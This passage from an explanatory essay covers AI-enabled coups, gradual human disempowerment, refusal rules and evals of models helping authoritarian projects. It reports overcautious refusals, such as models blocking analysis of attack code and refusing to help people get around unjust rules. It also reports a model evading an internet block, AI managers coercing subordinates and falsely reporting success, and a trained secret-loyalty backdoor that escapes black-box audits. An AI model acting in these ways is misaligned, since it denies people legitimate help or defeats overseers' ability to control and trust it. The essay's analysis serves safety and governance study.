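Both accounts treat the need for human cooperation as a safeguard that nobody designed, and imply that making AI obey its owners won't replace it. Their recommendations differ partly because one focuses on the threat from a small group and the other on the threat from competition among many.

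Sharing strong AI widely makes a coup harder, since other institutions can defend themselves. But it also gives more firms and governments the means to replace people, and each one that does so puts pressure on its rivals to follow. Limits on AI's role could slow the replacement. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. Enforcing these limits would take a powerful state, perhaps with access to every large AI system in the country, and that access would be useful to a leader planning a coup.

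Refusal by AI systems also protects better against a coup than against gradual loss. A model could decline to help a general surround a parliament. But it would have no reason to refuse a ministry that asks for a faster way to process benefit claims, even though a thousand such requests might leave the ministry with hardly any staff.

Keeping people as soldiers, judges and election officials, where refusal matters most, would help with both problems. It would cost money, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value people forgo because of a limit on AI use, the harder they will try to get around it. They regard such limits mostly as stopgaps.

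### Would leaders notice in time?

One objection to the gradual account is that leaders with good AI advice would foresee the drift. A president, a voter or a journalist could ask an honest system whether automating the tax office would weaken democracy in twenty years, and it would tell them. Past societies ended up with bad outcomes partly because they couldn't foresee them, and better forecasts would remove that cause.

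Forecasts don't remove the competition between countries, however. Suppose one country automates everything and grows 10% a year, while its rival keeps people in charge and grows 3%. After ten years, the ratio of the first economy to the second will have nearly doubled. The cautious country's leaders may understand exactly what automation will do to their citizens and still choose it, because they fear their rival more. To avoid this, they would need an agreement with the rival that each side could verify. Some leaders may also welcome people's gradual loss of influence, since they would be the last to lose theirs.

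Another objection is that gradual scenarios assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out. If the loss of influence led to unrest or damaged the institutions that finance and build AI, progress might slow and give people time to respond.

Kulveit and colleagues give no dates or probabilities for their scenario. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulated a version in which institutions neglect slow problems because urgent ones use up their money and experts. In the simulation, human ability to contest decisions fell past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with common safeguards. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts. The paper mainly recommends a budget for long-term work that can't be spent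 on emergencies, which is a form of protected slack.

The coup account also has weak points. Armies still need people to repair vehicles and guard buildings, and a plotter's opponents would have AI too. A plotter who replaced his human supporters would also have to trust systems he might not be able to check. If those systems acted against him, he would struggle to stop them with so few people on his side. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one would be more dangerous to everyone because of it.

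### Rules for refusing

If machines take over work that people could have refused, developers could make the machines able to refuse too. Several developers have published rules along these lines. Under Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, Claude should think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed, and refuse to help with them, even for Anthropic. It should judge legitimacy by whether people gain power through a fair process, stay accountable to courts or voters, and act openly. OpenAI's model specification rules out uses such as mass surveillance and undermining participation in civic life. Microsoft's draft code of conduct, from September 2026, emphasises human control and would require its models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around a rule.

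An AI model that always obeys will do work that people might refuse on grounds of conscience, whether its owner or a thief gives the orders. But if it acts on its own judgement, it could defy people who are in the right. Anthropic's compromise lets Claude decline openly but forbids it to lie, sabotage the work, or prevent people from correcting it or shutting it down.

Claude Opus 4.8's behavior supports that caution. In fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored, the model tried to get around a block on its internet access. In one case it reasoned that "this is getting into evasion territory", then went ahead because it considered the task legitimate. A model that can justify breaking a minor rule might also do so when much more is at stake.

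A model that accepts correction also accepts retraining, so an owner can train away its refusal. The refusal would still delay the owner and leave a record. To stop a determined owner, the company would need a rule that several people must approve any such retraining, and the rule would still depend on at least one of them being willing to say no.

An AI manager might also pressure a model that refuses. Compassion in Machine Learning's *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* describes a test in which a subordinate model declines a task. Anthropic was the only developer in the original study whose models, as managers, neither threatened the subordinate nor falsely reported success.

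### What models refuse in tests

*The Dictatorship Eval*, by the political scientist Andrew Hall, tested five leading models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios inspired by the methods of past authoritarian governments. Hall phrased the requests at six levels of difficulty. Other AI models scored the answers from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as resistance. Hall had not yet compared the scores with human ratings.

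Claude and ChatGPT resisted every direct request, and Gemini resisted most. Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80%. At the hardest level, Hall asked for a routine change to a program whose code plainly served an authoritarian purpose, and all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database. Claude Opus 4.6 improved the record-keeping in a program that gave worse answers to a company's critics, though it once declined to improve code for identifying dissidents.

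This matters because a real plotter would split up the work. A programmer who sees only one part of a surveillance system may not know its purpose either, but Hall's models could read the code that revealed it.

Anthropic then used Hall's test as the basis for one of its own measures, which covers cooperation with coup planning, election tampering and politically motivated surveillance or censorship. According to Free Systems, Hall's newsletter, the company uses the test for training as well as evaluation. Training on a test can raise scores without improving behaviour elsewhere, so Hall wants to keep new scenarios secret.

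*The Alignment Tax*, a blog post from Live in the Future, reports the results for 20 models on 103 scenarios set aside for testing, as of 20 July 2026.

| Model | Developer | Scenarios resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 91% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 85% |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 12% |

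Some models had become much better at recognising harmful programs. When a series of coding requests gradually built such a program, Claude Fable 5 resisted in 22 of 24 cases, while GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, resisted in 1 of 21. Kimi K3 is also Chinese but behaved differently, so country of origin doesn't determine the result. A plotter could choose the most compliant model that is capable enough for the job.

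High scores also need careful interpretation, because a model that refused everything would get full marks. Anthropic measures needless refusals separately, and found that Opus 4.8 made fewer of them than its predecessor while also being less likely to help with misuse, which shows that a model can improve on both.

Refusal was much rarer in *PowerBench* (2026). Models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power, 14.5% of requests to take power away from others, and 23.6% of requests that combined the two. The last figure is six percentage points higher than the sum of the other two, which suggests that models react to something specific about a power grab. Average refusal rates for individual models ranged from 1.3% to 35.2%. The difference from Hall's results is a reason not to treat any single percentage as the chance that AI would refuse to help with a coup.

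A business or agency that deploys a model can also weaken its resistance without retraining it, by giving it standing instructions known as a system prompt. *AuAu* (2026) found that a simple authoritarian system prompt greatly strengthened authoritarian tendencies in 15 of 17 models. Hall thinks that the head of a leading AI company or a powerful official will always be able to get around a model's safeguards, and that restraining such people will take rules outside the model.

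### Who decides what is illegitimate?

Refusal can also protect bad rulers, because a model that is reluctant to break rules may end up helping whoever already makes them. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4% of these requests. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* reports a test in which ten commercial models were asked to write flyers and poems criticising governments. They refused 14% of requests about permissive countries and 34% of requests about restrictive ones.

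Refusals can also hinder people defending themselves. Live in the Future reports that after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the leading commercial models blocked staff requests to analyse the attack because the evidence contained real attack code. The staff instead ran GLM 5.2, the model that had resisted only one of the 21 coding cases, on their own computers.

Developers currently write most of these rules. The case against this, as Hall sets it out, is that an honest city government and a repressive one could make the same request for a "citizen engagement" score, and elected governments already have laws for telling the two apart. The US defence department made much the same argument against Anthropic's limits on military use. But a government that wrote the rules could define its opponents' protests as an attempted coup.

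The wording of rules on what AI systems must refuse affects how much power the people who write them gain. A rule against "illegitimate power" leaves much more to the judgment of the model and the company that trained it than a rule against helping to stop a legislature from meeting or a court from hearing a case. A legislature could pass a short list of specific rules in public and let courts settle disputes about them. The list would miss new methods of seizing power, so it would work best as a minimum that developers could add to, as long as they published their additions.

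### Looking for a hidden loyalty

None of these rules helps if a model only appears to follow them. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of an open model to favour one politician. Under narrow conditions, each model encouraged users to take extreme action to benefit that politician, but otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant. At every size, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations that met the conditions and at most 2.5% of similar conversations that didn't.

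The researchers then tried to find the loyalty without looking at the models' internal workings. They used five questioning techniques and made 30 attempts with each on every model. When the auditor didn't know which politician the model favoured, every attempt failed, even if the auditor knew what triggered the behaviour. When the auditor knew the politician, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model, and many other tests still found nothing. An automated auditing agent also couldn't reliably tell the altered models from untouched ones.

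An auditor who samples conversations at random can easily miss an AI system's hidden loyalty if it appears only under rare conditions. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 meets those conditions, and the loyalty appears in 70% of those conversations. An auditor who reads 1,000 random conversations has about a 7% chance of seeing it at least once. If the system has ten million conversations a day, the loyalty would appear in about 700 of them.

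Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor that rated training samples for concern could pick out harmful examples even when they were a small part of the data, though it made more mistakes as they became rarer. Auditors who can examine a model's internal workings may also do better. But both methods need the developer's cooperation, and the developer's leaders may be the ones who planted the loyalty. An outside inspector would need training records that those leaders couldn't edit.

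The experiment shows that hidden loyalties are technically possible and that a clean result from outside questioning is weak evidence of their absence. It tested only one type of loyalty in a single family of fairly small models, so it can't show how well auditors would do against the strongest systems.

### Ten officials and ten copies

Suppose a ministry allows the release of a powerful AI system only after ten officials have signed. A minister wants an improper release approved, and each official independently has a 30% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten will sign is only 2.8%.

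Real officials don't decide fully independently of one another. If there is a 20% chance that some shared pressure, such as a threat to their jobs, makes them all comply, the minister's chance of success rises to about 22%.

The ministry then replaces the officials with ten copies of one model. The model also refuses 30% of the time, but its answer depends on how the minister words the request. Every copy reads the same file, so a wording that persuades one nearly always persuades the rest. The minister now succeeds 70% of the time, as if only one signature were needed.

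He can also practise on a private copy of the system. If he tests three different wordings, the chance that at least one works is 97%. A failed attempt with human officials would have warned someone.

| Who has to sign | Chance that an improper release gets all ten signatures |
|---|---|
| Ten independent officials | 3% |
| Ten officials who may face a shared pressure | 22% |
| Ten copies of one model | 70% |
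| Ten copies, after the minister tests three wordings | 97% |

Replacing ten officials with ten copies of one AI system exposes the process to common-cause failure, but in ordinary times the change would look like progress. If any one official can block a release and each wrongly objects to 5% of good ones, ten officials who err independently will block about 40% of good releases. Ten copies with the same error rate will block only 5%, because they all make the same mistakes, and they will answer within minutes. The ministry could truthfully report that the new system was faster and fairer.

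Using models from several developers would help, but perhaps less than expected, because developers train on much of the same text with similar methods. In Hall's first test, models from five companies all failed on requests hidden in code. Keeping some people would help more. If five officials stayed and copies replaced the other five, even a minister who had practised would succeed only about 16% of the time, provided the officials didn't rely on the model to tell them what was in the file.

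### AI on the side of the overseers

AI could also make institutions easier to watch. While training Opus 4.8, Anthropic used AI tools to review several hundred thousand records of the model's behaviour, far more than its staff could have read. AI investigators ran about 2,600 test sessions for the main behavioural audit. A regulator with similar tools could read every record a company gave it instead of a small sample. AI officials might also be harder to bribe than human ones.

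Anthropic's audit also shows a difficulty with this. Both investigators and the system that reviewed a draft of their findings were versions of Claude. The reviewer found no false statements but pointed out gaps, including the lack of any test for a model that behaves well only to do well in training. When Anthropic didn't tell the reviewer to ignore its review of the previous model, the reviewer found that review and wrote a very similar one. The UK AI Security Institute and another outside organisation also tested the model, which gave some protection against blind spots that Claude models share.

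The public could have AI help too. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would represent individual citizens and keep up with decisions too fast or complex for people to follow. A citizen's delegate might read a 900-page bill overnight and point out a clause that postpones an election. Hall wants AI to improve people's ability to govern themselves.

Whether such tools restrain the powerful depends on who controls them. If a parliament uses a model configured by a ministry to question that ministry, it may get the ministry's own answers in more convincing prose. The parliament would need its own model from a different supplier, staff who can check that model, and a legal right to the ministry's original records. It would have to set aside money and time for all of this before it knew what it was looking for.
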